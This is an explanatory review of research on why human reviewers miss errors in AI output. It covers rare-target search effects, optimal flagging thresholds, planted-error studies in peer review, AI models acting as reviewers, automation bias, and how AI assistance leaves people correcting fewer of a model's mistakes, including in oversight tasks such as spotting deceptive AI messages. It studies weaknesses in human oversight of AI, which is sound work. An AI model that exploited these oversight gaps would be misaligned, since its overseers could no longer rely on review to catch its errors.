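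Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to come from people applying a stricter criterion for reporting a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a low target prevalence (1 to 30%, usually 2 to 5%) with one of 40 to 60%. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. They found no sign that professionals shifted less than novices.

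The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. They still expect almost any new study to find a shift in the same direction.

As Evans and colleagues recount, Gur and colleagues found in a laboratory study that prevalence did not change the "area under the curve", a common measure of how well radiologists separate healthy cases from diseased ones. This result is compatible with a shift in radiologists' criterion for calling something a disease, because the measure covers every possible criterion at once and stays the same when only the criterion moves. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as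 one would expect if they saw equally well but had become more reluctant to call something a disease.

People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In an eye-tracking study that Becker and colleagues cite, targets appeared in 10% of displays, and 76% of the misses happened because people never looked at the target. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a similar task. Those who searched longer before answering that no target was there tended to be much more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Mitroff thinks stopping early is usually sensible. He remarked in Medical Xpress (2013) that people don't want to waste energy looking for something they seldom see.

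Stopping early can't be the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues had some participants watch letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key whenever a target appeared. These participants couldn't end the search early, but rarity reduced their detection about as much as it did for people who searched still pictures. Becker and colleagues suggest that a rare target has to stand out more to get people's attention.

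An earlier explanation was that people see the rare target but press the "nothing there" key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people no longer missed rare targets more often when they could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that other researchers have failed to replicate this finding, and Mitroff later co-wrote the study of the phone game.

The newest explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. Their minds wandered more when targets were rare, and they missed more targets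 when their minds wandered. Prevalence usually added little to the researchers' predictions once they took mind wandering into account.

Dewis and colleagues were surprised by this and don't claim that boredom explains everything. Some of their comparisons between explanations were close, and researchers can't randomly assign people to daydream. Their timing data also point to a second cause. People in the low-prevalence group decided faster overall, which daydreaming can't explain, because people whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that a display was empty.

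The reason reviewers miss rare errors matters when the errors are serious. A stricter criterion for reporting errors mainly makes a reviewer miss borderline cases, so the reviewer should still report an error as blatant as a hospital in "Health City". A reviewer who is distracted or has stopped reading can miss blatant errors too. People can also relax a criterion on purpose when they know that a miss would have serious consequences, which is easier than deciding to stop being bored.

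### How strict a reviewer should be

A worked example shows how much the criterion alone could do. Suppose a reviewer gives every AI output a suspicion score. Correct outputs score 0 on average and outputs with an error score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's sensitivity d′ is then 2. The reviewer flags every output above some threshold, and the threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is:

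**best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(correct outputs per error × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

If half the outputs contain an error and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1. That is one standard deviation below the average error, so the reviewer misses 16% of errors and also flags 16% of correct outputs. If only 1% of outputs contain an error, there are 99 correct outputs for each incorrect one. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the best threshold rises to 3.3 and the reviewer misses about 90% of errors, even though their ability to recognise an error is the same.

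The table shows how the best policy changes when misses cost more, for 10,000 outputs of which 100 contain an error.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Errors missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 90 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 56 | 158 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 1,000 | −0.2 | 2 | 5,565 |

Many employers would reward the reviewer in the top row, who misses 90 of the 100 errors but makes only 95 mistakes in total, including five false alarms. The reviewer who catches 84 errors makes nearly 1,600 mistakes. Passing everything without reading it would produce only 100. Evans and colleagues similarly point out that in ordinary life it is usually wise to doubt that an object in the sky was a flying saucer.

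When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its severity exactly offsets the rarity and the miss rate returns to 16%. The same can happen with severe and minor errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, the severe ones were 99 times rarer than the minor ones and 100 times worse. A reviewer who recognised both kinds equally well and set a threshold for each according to the stakes would miss almost the same share of each, so the covariance between harm and miss rate would be close to zero. If harm rose faster than rarity, the covariance would be negative.

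So rarity doesn't have to make serious errors harder to catch. But the reviewer has to know which statements would be dangerous if wrong, before knowing whether they are wrong. This is often easy, since a diagnosis matters more than a greeting. It is harder when the danger depends on a small word, like the "null" that disappeared from a patient's test result. The reviewer, and whoever pays for the reviewer's time, also has to accept false alarms, about 19 for each error caught at a cost ratio of 99.

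Radiologists clearly take the stakes into account. In the clinic they flagged 20% of the healthy mammograms that Evans and colleagues had inserted, whereas someone trying only to minimize errors at that prevalence would have flagged almost none. They still missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% in the session. Their false alarm rate in the session was 27%, though the difference from the clinic could easily be chance. If the two false alarm rates are taken at face value, the model above implies that a change of criterion large enough to explain the difference would raise misses from 12% to about 17%. The larger actual rise suggests that the radiologists were also searching less thoroughly in the clinic, but 50 healthy cases are too few to measure false alarms precisely.

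### Do people act on the stakes?

Several experiments have used money to make rare targets matter more. Navalpakkam and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a simple search and penalised them for misses. Large enough rewards restored detection of rare targets, according to both Hadjipanayi and colleagues and Kunar and colleagues. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite contradictory findings from Won and Leber and from Clark and Gilchrist.

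Hadjipanayi and colleagues' own experiments come closest to a reviewer's task of looking for common minor errors and rare serious ones. Each experiment had 36 participants, recruited online, who kept three possible targets in mind and searched under time pressure through displays that contained at most one of them. Some targets appeared more often than others. In one experiment every target earned the same number of points, and in another the rarer targets earned more. The unequal rewards made people faster at finding the rare targets and less likely to miss them, but how often a target appeared still affected performance more than its reward did.

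The points only earned entries in a lottery for £25, so higher stakes might well have had a larger effect. Time pressure may have mattered too. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people collected many targets from each display and could move on whenever they liked. They went for the most valuable items even when those were the rarest. A reviewer with a long queue probably works in conditions more like the timed search.

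Money is also a different motive from the thought that someone might die. Kunar and colleagues tried other kinds of motivation on students and other volunteers with no medical training. In their first experiment, 60 people looked through 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass pasted in. After each block, the researchers told some of them that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, which was untrue. These people then missed fewer cancers than people who got no message, but they also raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling cancers from normal mammograms. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect.

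In another experiment, false feedback about both misses and false alarms led people to raise more false alarms but didn't reduce misses. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but not cancers, perhaps because a search for cancer already feels important. Yet Kunar and colleagues found that people who were told about the task's medical importance beforehand missed fewer cancers than people who weren't.

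So people do respond to stakes, but incompletely, and often by flagging more of everything. This suggests that reviewers miss more harmful errors in AI output more often, but that the effect is weaker than rarity alone would produce. None of these experiments shows how much weaker, because how people act when a few lottery tickets are at stake is weak evidence of how a doctor would weigh a fatal dose.

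### When nobody tells reviewers what they missed

Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 what looks like the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. As Caruso and colleagues describe it, people sorted items one at a time into categories with no sharp boundary between them, without feedback on their answers. When one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they had previously left out, an effect Levari and colleagues called *prevalence-induced concept change*. A reviewer who behaved this way would treat milder errors as serious when serious ones became rare, which would produce more false alarms but no extra misses.

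Feedback may determine whether people miss more targets or raise more false alarms when targets are rare. People who are told after each answer that there was nothing to find come to expect nothing, while those who are never told may start to suspect, after many empty displays, that they are overlooking something. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, ran the same letter search with and without feedback, with a target in 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were less common. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

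Caruso and colleagues found a similar pattern across the literature, where the shift towards a stricter criterion was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer than in studies that gave none. They conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for many real jobs. This caution probably applies to reviewers of AI output, who seldom hear about the errors they let through.

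Reviewers who get no feedback may still miss rare errors more often. Neither Dewis and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues gave feedback, and people in both studies still missed more of the rare targets. This may be because their rare targets appeared 10% of the time, while Cox's appeared 20% of the time and so weren't very rare. Wolfe notes that radiologists and airport screeners get only partial feedback at best, and the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues still missed 30% of cancers. Researchers have also tried to change people's expectations by adding extra targets, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and this could help reviewers of AI output too.

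### From pictures to AI output

Participants in these experiments searched for tumours, tools, letters and shapes. None reviewed AI-written text or code with different error rates, so the results apply to AI review only by analogy.

Parts of the analogy hold. A reviewer of a long report has to decide how many claims to look up, and someone who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty reports will be tempted to look up fewer, which is the same as ending a search early. Boredom surely affects readers too. A reviewer also has to decide how odd a claim must look before it is worth checking.

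But a false alarm often causes less trouble when the reviewer is checking text. A radiologist who flags a healthy mammogram brings a woman back for more tests, whereas a reviewer who doubts a citation may be able to settle the doubt in a minute by looking it up. In the formula above, less troublesome false alarms lower the best threshold, just as more harmful misses do, so a reviewer of text could sensibly be far more suspicious than a radiologist. This doesn't help where checking is slow, for example where the reviewer would have to repeat an experiment.

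It is also unclear what "rare" means in text. Suppose one AI-drafted note in five contains an error, and each note makes 40 separate statements. The prevalence of errors is then 20% if the reviewer judges it by note, and about 0.5% if the reviewer judges it by statement. Studies of picture searches suggest that a prevalence of 20% should impair detection only a little, while 0.5% should impair it a lot. Experiments in which people search for Ts among Ls cannot settle which prevalence would determine a doctor's alertness.

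If the analogy does hold, more accurate AI systems will make their reviewers worse at catching the remaining errors, even before the reviewers start to trust the systems more. But more errors won't necessarily get through. At the miss rates that Kunar and colleagues quote from the 2005 experiment, people searching 10,000 pictures would miss about 350 tools if half the pictures contained one, and about 30 if only 1% did.

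## The view that serious errors are easier to notice

Many severe errors plainly look more suspicious than minor ones, contrary to the assumption behind the calculations about rare errors. A nurse will notice if an AI system lists a 70-kilogram patient's weight as 700 kilograms, even if the system rarely gets weights wrong, but may miss an error of 2 kilograms. If the most damaging errors are usually the large ones, reviewers should catch a bigger share of them than of less damaging ones.

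Experiments with people and AI reviewers find that large errors are easier to catch than small ones. It is less clear whether harmful errors are also easier to catch, because most of these experiments graded errors by how far they were from the truth, not by the damage they would do.

### Why a large error should stand out

In the earlier example of a reviewer who rarely sees an error, errors had an average suspicion score of 2, and the reviewer missed about 90% of them with a threshold of 3.3. If one kind of error is twice as conspicuous, with an average score of 4, the reviewer misses only 24% of that kind with the same threshold. So reviewers can notice a large error even if it is rare and they don't know what is at stake.

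Large errors also conflict with more of the surrounding information. A weight of 700 kilograms doesn't fit the patient's height, the drug doses or the fact that he walked into the clinic, whereas a weight of 72 kilograms conflicts only with the scale reading. If each conflict gives the reviewer a 20% chance of noticing, an error with one conflict gets through 80% of the time, one with five gets through 33% of the time, and one with ten gets through 11% of the time. The last two figures are probably too low because they depend on the chances being independent. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject may miss all ten conflicts for the same reason.

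People also look harder where mistakes would matter. A pharmacist will check the dose before the spelling of the patient's street. Volunteers who learned beforehand that their search was medically important missed fewer cancers. Unlike the other two arguments, this one is about harm itself, so it could apply even to errors that are dangerous but small.

Cracks in aircraft parts are close to an ideal case of serious flaws being easier to notice. The probability that an inspection finds a crack rises with the crack's length, from near zero for hairline cracks towards certainty for long ones. Longer cracks are also closer to breaking the part, so inspectors are best at finding the most dangerous ones. The same is true of AI output to the extent that the features that make an error more harmful also make it easier to see.

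### Experts checking an AI judge

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often people catch errors of different sizes. They built an AI judge that watches a teaching video and scores it from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, visual design and whether the vocabulary suits the intended student. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention that some scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's real score.

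A rating of 1 or 2 counted as a catch. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They gave the same low ratings to 10% of the roughly correct scores. With that false alarm rate, the three catch rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4, so each extra point of error added around 0.35. The increase is almost linear, but that is probably luck, since there were only 26 planted errors.

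The two-point errors may have been hard to catch because they could pass for ordinary differences of opinion. When the experts independently scored the same quality of the same video, the standard deviation of their scores was about one point. But part of the rise may have occurred because the videos with four-point errors were easier to judge. On a scale from 1 to 5, a planted score can be four points off only if the AI's real score was 1 or 5, and videos with those scores are probably the clearest cases.

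Dong and colleagues graded errors by visible size, not by harm. A four-point error about visual design could matter less to a student than a two-point error about factual accuracy. The closest they came to measuring harm was comparing planted scores that were too generous with those that were too harsh. The experts caught 51% of the generous scores and 40% of the harsh ones. Too generous a score could put a bad video in front of a class, while too harsh a score wastes a good one, so the experts may have been better at catching the more harmful kind. But only nine of the errors were too generous, and the two kinds may have differed in average size.

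The researchers also left out planted errors that an expert could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. One of the videos contained a real error of this sort. The narrator said that cells copy their DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but they copy it before meiosis begins. The AI judge flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The mistake is obvious to a biologist, and a student who learned it would have a basic fact wrong. A large error is easier to notice when it is far from what the reviewer expects, so its size doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know what to expect.

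### Journal reviewers and major errors

Evidence from medical peer review is more closely related to harm. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested short training courses for reviewers and found that they made little difference. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers for the journal *BMJ* agreed to take part, knowing that the papers belonged to a study.

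According to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.05 of the nine major errors (29 to 34%), depending on the paper, and 0.85 to 1.09 of the five minor ones (17 to 22%). They therefore found a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones in every paper, and each paper had hundreds of reviewers.

This is the best evidence from human reviewers for the view, because "major" and "minor" seem to describe how badly an error undermines a trial, not how odd it looks. But it doesn't control for the errors' visible size or show what happens when serious errors are rare. Each paper contained more major errors than minor ones, the reverse of most ordinary work, so rarity couldn't have made the major errors harder to notice and may have made the minor ones harder to notice.

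Reviewers also don't always write down every error they notice. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to condemn the paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for the *BMJ* described telling the journal that it had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. This was probably the experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in which 221 reviewers commented on an average of two of eight planted weaknesses. That average doesn't separate grave weaknesses from slight ones, and any such count may be too low because other reviewers may also have stopped early.

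Reviewers who stop early or want to keep a report short will presumably list the worst flaws first. If so, some of the gap between how often they report major and minor errors comes from what they thought worth mentioning. This is a serious problem for psychological conclusions about what reviewers notice, since they may see minor errors just as well. It matters less to anyone who relies on the review, because an error that a reviewer noticed but didn't mention will usually stay in the paper, so reporting the worst errors first still prevents more harm.

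The catch rate also varied a great deal among the major errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported that reviewers most often found biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not assigned to the trial's two groups by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject. This need not mean that the first group read more carefully, since finding the flaw is a good reason to reject. Reviewers were worse at finding major errors related to the study's context. Randomisation is one of the first things people learn to check in a trial, so the pattern fits the idea that people find serious errors more often where they have learned to look.

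### AI systems as reviewers

Two experiments graded planted errors in more detail, but their reviewers were AI models. A model doesn't get bored the way a person does, and it may draw on research a human reviewer has never read. The results show which errors leave evidence a capable reader could use, but they are weak evidence of what a tired doctor would catch.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested 12 systems on 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, with 357 planted errors that were subtle, clear or blatant. Catch rates rose as errors became more blatant for most types of error, and on average across the types for almost all the systems. The three strongest systems caught 57 to 73% of even the subtle errors. Two small models trained specially for reviewing caught fewer than 5% of the blatant ones, so making an error more obvious doesn't help a reviewer that can't do the checking.

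The kind of error mattered about as much as the level. On the astrophysics papers, the systems that weren't required to open the cited papers caught at most 27% of citation errors, while the one system that had to open them caught 47%. Some of the systems that weren't required to open the cited papers still caught 80% or more of errors in numbers. A citation error can reverse a cited paper's conclusion and still look normal to a reader who has only the citing sentence.

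The severity of one error had no measurable effect on whether a system caught the others in the same paper. The *BMJ* reviewers, by contrast, could reject a paper for one grave flaw and stop looking for more.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors, labelled critical, major or minor, in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The same model then reviewed them. When it was given only the finished piece in a new session, it caught 40% of the critical errors, 29% of the major ones and 18% of the minor ones. When it also had the full history of the writing session, it caught 32% of both the critical and the major errors and 22% of the minor ones. Song didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

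The label "critical" may not measure harm, because Song chose the labels when planting the errors and doesn't describe any separate rating of the damage each could do. The type of error again affected detection more than the label did. Starting afresh, the model caught 48% of factual errors and 13% of errors that would cause trouble only in the setting where someone used the work.

### Large is not the same as harmful

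The examples in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* show that an error's size can be a poor guide to its harm. The table lists five of the paper's planted errors, with their labels and the likely result if a reader relied on the altered passage.

| Change to the paper | Label | Result if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| "Effect" becomes "affect" | Subtle | None |
| A sum starts at n = 0 instead of n = 1, in a formula that divides by n² | Subtle | The formula divides by zero and can't be used |
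| A coefficient in an equation changes from 2 to 4 | Subtle | One term is twice as large as it should be |
| The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies instead of 14 | Blatant | Someone who reads only the abstract thinks the sample was ten times larger |
| An added sentence divides a whole into 40% and 75% | Blatant | Probably little, since no reader can use shares that add up to 115% |

The "subtle" level includes both a harmless spelling mistake and an error that makes a formula wrong. For general errors, such as typos and contradictions, the scale runs roughly from harmless to misleading, so a catch rate that rises along the scale supports the view that harmful errors are easier to notice. The scale for mathematics runs from small changes in notation to large ones, so a similar rise there is little evidence of whether harmful errors are easier to notice.

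*Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* has the opposite design, since it graded errors by their consequences. It examined 38 errors that journals had corrected in reports of clinical trials. Six were major, meaning that they affected the trial's conclusions, 20 were minor and 12 were trivial. One major error gave the study length as 158 weeks instead of 216. In another, a table showed severe adverse events instead of serious ones. In drug trials, "severe" describes how intense a symptom is, while "serious" covers outcomes such as death or hospitalization, so one similar-looking word changed how safe the drug appeared.

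All 38 errors had got into print, so, like a list of AI incidents, they can't give a catch rate.

Software has similar cases. In 2014 Apple fixed a flaw that made its devices skip a check on the identity of secure websites. The cause was a line of code that accidentally duplicated the correct line above it. An attacker could have used the flaw to intercept private traffic, while a misaligned button on the same device would have been obvious to users but harmless.

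A pharmacist who knows a drug will probably notice a misplaced decimal point in its dose, the usual medical example of a serious error that is easy to miss. Changing 0.5 milligrams to 5 alters almost nothing on the page, but it multiplies the dose by ten. The view that serious errors are easier to notice therefore holds up against this example when the reviewer knows the normal range and the range is narrow. It holds up poorly when doses vary so widely between patients that both figures are believable, or when the error isn't a matter of degree. If a note names the wrong knee, for example, someone who hasn't seen the patient would find either knee equally believable.

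### Separating harm from size

There is good evidence that reviewers are more likely to catch an error the further it is from what they expect, and moderately good evidence that journal reviewers report more of the errors that matter to a paper's conclusions. Neither finding shows that harm itself makes an error easier to catch, which affects how far the results will apply to a new AI system.

Reviewers can catch a larger share of harmful errors than of harmless ones simply because the harmful ones are more often conspicuous, and a change in the system can reverse this. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of conspicuous errors and 30% of inconspicuous ones, regardless of harm. If 80% of a system's harmful errors and 50% of its harmless ones are conspicuous, the reviewers will catch 54% of the harmful errors and 45% of the harmless ones. If retraining leaves only 20% of the remaining harmful errors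 conspicuous, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, will catch 36% of the harmful errors and still 45% of the harmless ones.

An experiment could separate the effect of an error's seriousness from that of its oddness by planting errors in pairs. Each pair would make the same change, such as swapping "left" and "right", once in the plan for an operation and once in a remark about which hand the patient writes with. Doctors would rate the potential harm of each error without knowing which ones reviewers had caught, perhaps on the scale from 0 to 5 that the Californian physicians used for AI-drafted notes. Other people would rate how odd each error looks. If reviewers caught the dangerous error more often than an equally odd but less harmful one, they must have paid more attention where the stakes were higher. The experiment would have to be fairly large, since telling a catch rate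 of 50% from one of 40% takes nearly 400 independent judgements of each kind of error. Dong and colleagues had only 312 judgements of planted errors in all, and these weren't all independent because they came from the same 12 people.

A hospital that only wants to know how much harm its reviewers let through today needs the catch rate at each level of independently judged harm, not the pairs. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether reviewers caught the dangerous errors because they were dangerous or because they looked strange. The reason matters when the hospital installs a new version of the software, because that version's dangerous errors may no longer look strange.

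## The view that review is weak for errors of every kind

The *BMJ* reviewers reported a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones, but they still failed to report about 70% of the major ones. An editor who relied on them would gain more from better reviewing in general than from knowing which errors they tended to overlook. People who check AI output may likewise miss so many errors of every kind that it hardly matters whether the more harmful ones are harder to catch.

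The usual explanation is *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output without checking it enough, typically because the system is right most of the time. A reviewer who isn't really checking is as likely to miss a fatal error as a typo.

Recent experiments show that both doctors and people recruited online miss a large share of AI errors. The experiments are much weaker evidence that people miss serious and trivial errors equally often.

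### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

The experiment that best fits this view is Biro and colleagues' 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a planted error, and the errors differed greatly in how much they could have harmed a patient.

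| Error in the draft | Kind | Likely result if the patient relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Factual | Probably little, unless the typo produced the name of another medicine |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Factual | A missed or badly timed dose |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | Delayed treatment of a condition that can kill |
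| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | Omission | Delayed treatment of an emergency that can kill within days |

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. This was the most dangerous error, and no other was missed more often. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed 66.6% of the errors on average. One of the 20 physicians fixed all four drafts.

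Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least four others must therefore have edited the draft and still left the error in.

Rarity probably explains little of this, since 22% of the drafts contained an error and the low-prevalence effect is usually small at that level. Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one draft with an error.

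Physicians missed a typo and a medical emergency at similar rates, as we would expect if review were equally weak for every kind of error. But 20 physicians are too few to show that the true rates are similar. If 15 of 20 miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, and if 13 miss it, anywhere from 43% to 82%. Error type also varied with severity, since the two gravest errors were omissions and the two milder ones were factual. If physicians pay more attention to grave errors but find omissions harder to see, the two tendencies could have cancelled out.

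### Why people accept wrong answers

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Deferring to a good system is often sensible, so this tendency is not simply a failing.

Suppose an AI system correctly classifies 96% of heart recordings as normal or abnormal, a doctor working alone gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 22 of every 100 recordings. The AI will be right about 19 of these and the doctor about three. A doctor who always defers to the AI will therefore make far fewer mistakes than one who never does, but will catch none of the AI's errors.

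This kind of deference produces the same miss rate at every level of harm only if the doctor ignores the stakes. A doctor who would much rather order a needless test than overlook a diseased heart could order one whenever the AI calls a recording normal and the doctor disagrees.

People also defer far more than this reasoning could justify. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion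 was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

None of this shows that people defer more to AI than to other people. A wrong suggestion from a colleague might mislead them just as much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. The work deserved either 8 or 2, so the mark was always wrong by three points. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right mark.

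The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the correct mark. A teacher who left the suggested mark unchanged would have been three points off.

| Suggested mark | Gap when it came from a colleague | Gap when it came from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or about 22%, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. The label made no reliable difference when the mark was too generous. The estimate was a narrowing of 0.11 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a narrowing of 0.63 to a widening of 0.41.

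Most of the gap therefore appeared no matter who had suggested the mark. This supports the idea that review is weak in general, and suggests that distrust of AI alone wouldn't fix it. But Goulas and colleagues had no group of teachers who graded the same work without a suggested mark, so some of the gap may not come from deference. For example, a teacher may think 2 out of 10 is too discouraging for a child who tried. In their comments, several teachers said they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account.

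It is also unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI grader was more competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both cases. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Some of these comparisons were too imprecise to be conclusive, but they give no reason to expect familiarity with technology to make someone a better reviewer.

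### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

AI can also help people review AI output, for example by suggesting a verdict or breaking a hard question into easier ones. This help could make people more accurate overall but worse at correcting the AI, because they would agree with it more often both when it is right and when it is wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for this pattern in 35,613 judgements by 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a factual claim was true. At least three people answered each question without help, and at least three more answered it with each of two kinds of help. The researchers took the most common answer in each group.

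For one kind of help, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that people would be less tempted to pick the one it rated highest. For the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could change those answers and had to supply the missing ones.

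| Questions | Accuracy without help → with Sonnet's help | Accuracy without help → with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| The model got wrong when working alone | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| The model got right when working alone | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet got about 65% of the questions right. A gain of 7.3 points on those questions added 4.8 points to overall accuracy, while a loss of 16.1 points on the other 35% took away 5.6. Anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that people were now correcting far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

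When the model preferred a wrong answer, people rarely chose a correct one from the list. In the task about deceptive messages, only 11% of those who chose a listed answer did, although they couldn't see which answer the model preferred. With the other kind of help, people often had little left to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

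One question shows how persuasive the models' help could be. People had to say which of two chatbot replies about music and hormones a user had preferred. The preferred reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Three people without help chose correctly. The help from both models included a comment that the mention of the film seemed unprompted, and all six people who had that help chose the other reply. The comment misled them, though it was reasonable because nobody could see the earlier conversation.

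Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or care. Just 11 people made all the unaided judgements on the household robot tasks. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people, so their help was worse than it could have been. Some of the drop may therefore reflect poor advice more than a general tendency to copy the AI.

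The results also count against the strongest version of this view, that people are bad at catching every kind of error. Without help, people correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for the robot, but in the task about deceptive messages their accuracy was about 47%, no better than chance. This may be because most adults know what is dangerous in a kitchen, but few have practised spotting deception by an AI system.

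### Answering before the AI does

If people go along with the AI because they see its answer first, it might help to ask them to commit to their own answer beforehand, as Shi and colleagues suggest. Psychologists call such techniques *cognitive forcing* because they make people think about a problem before they can rely on someone else's solution.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the technique with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy. Half saw the advice before they listened. The others listened and answered before seeing the advice, and could then change their answer.

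The researchers had edited the advice so that it got steadily worse. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally none. For the last ten, they also paired the sound with a picture of sound waves from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors and missed 42%. They missed a smaller share than Biro's physicians did, but someone who ignored the advice and guessed would have caught half of the errors.

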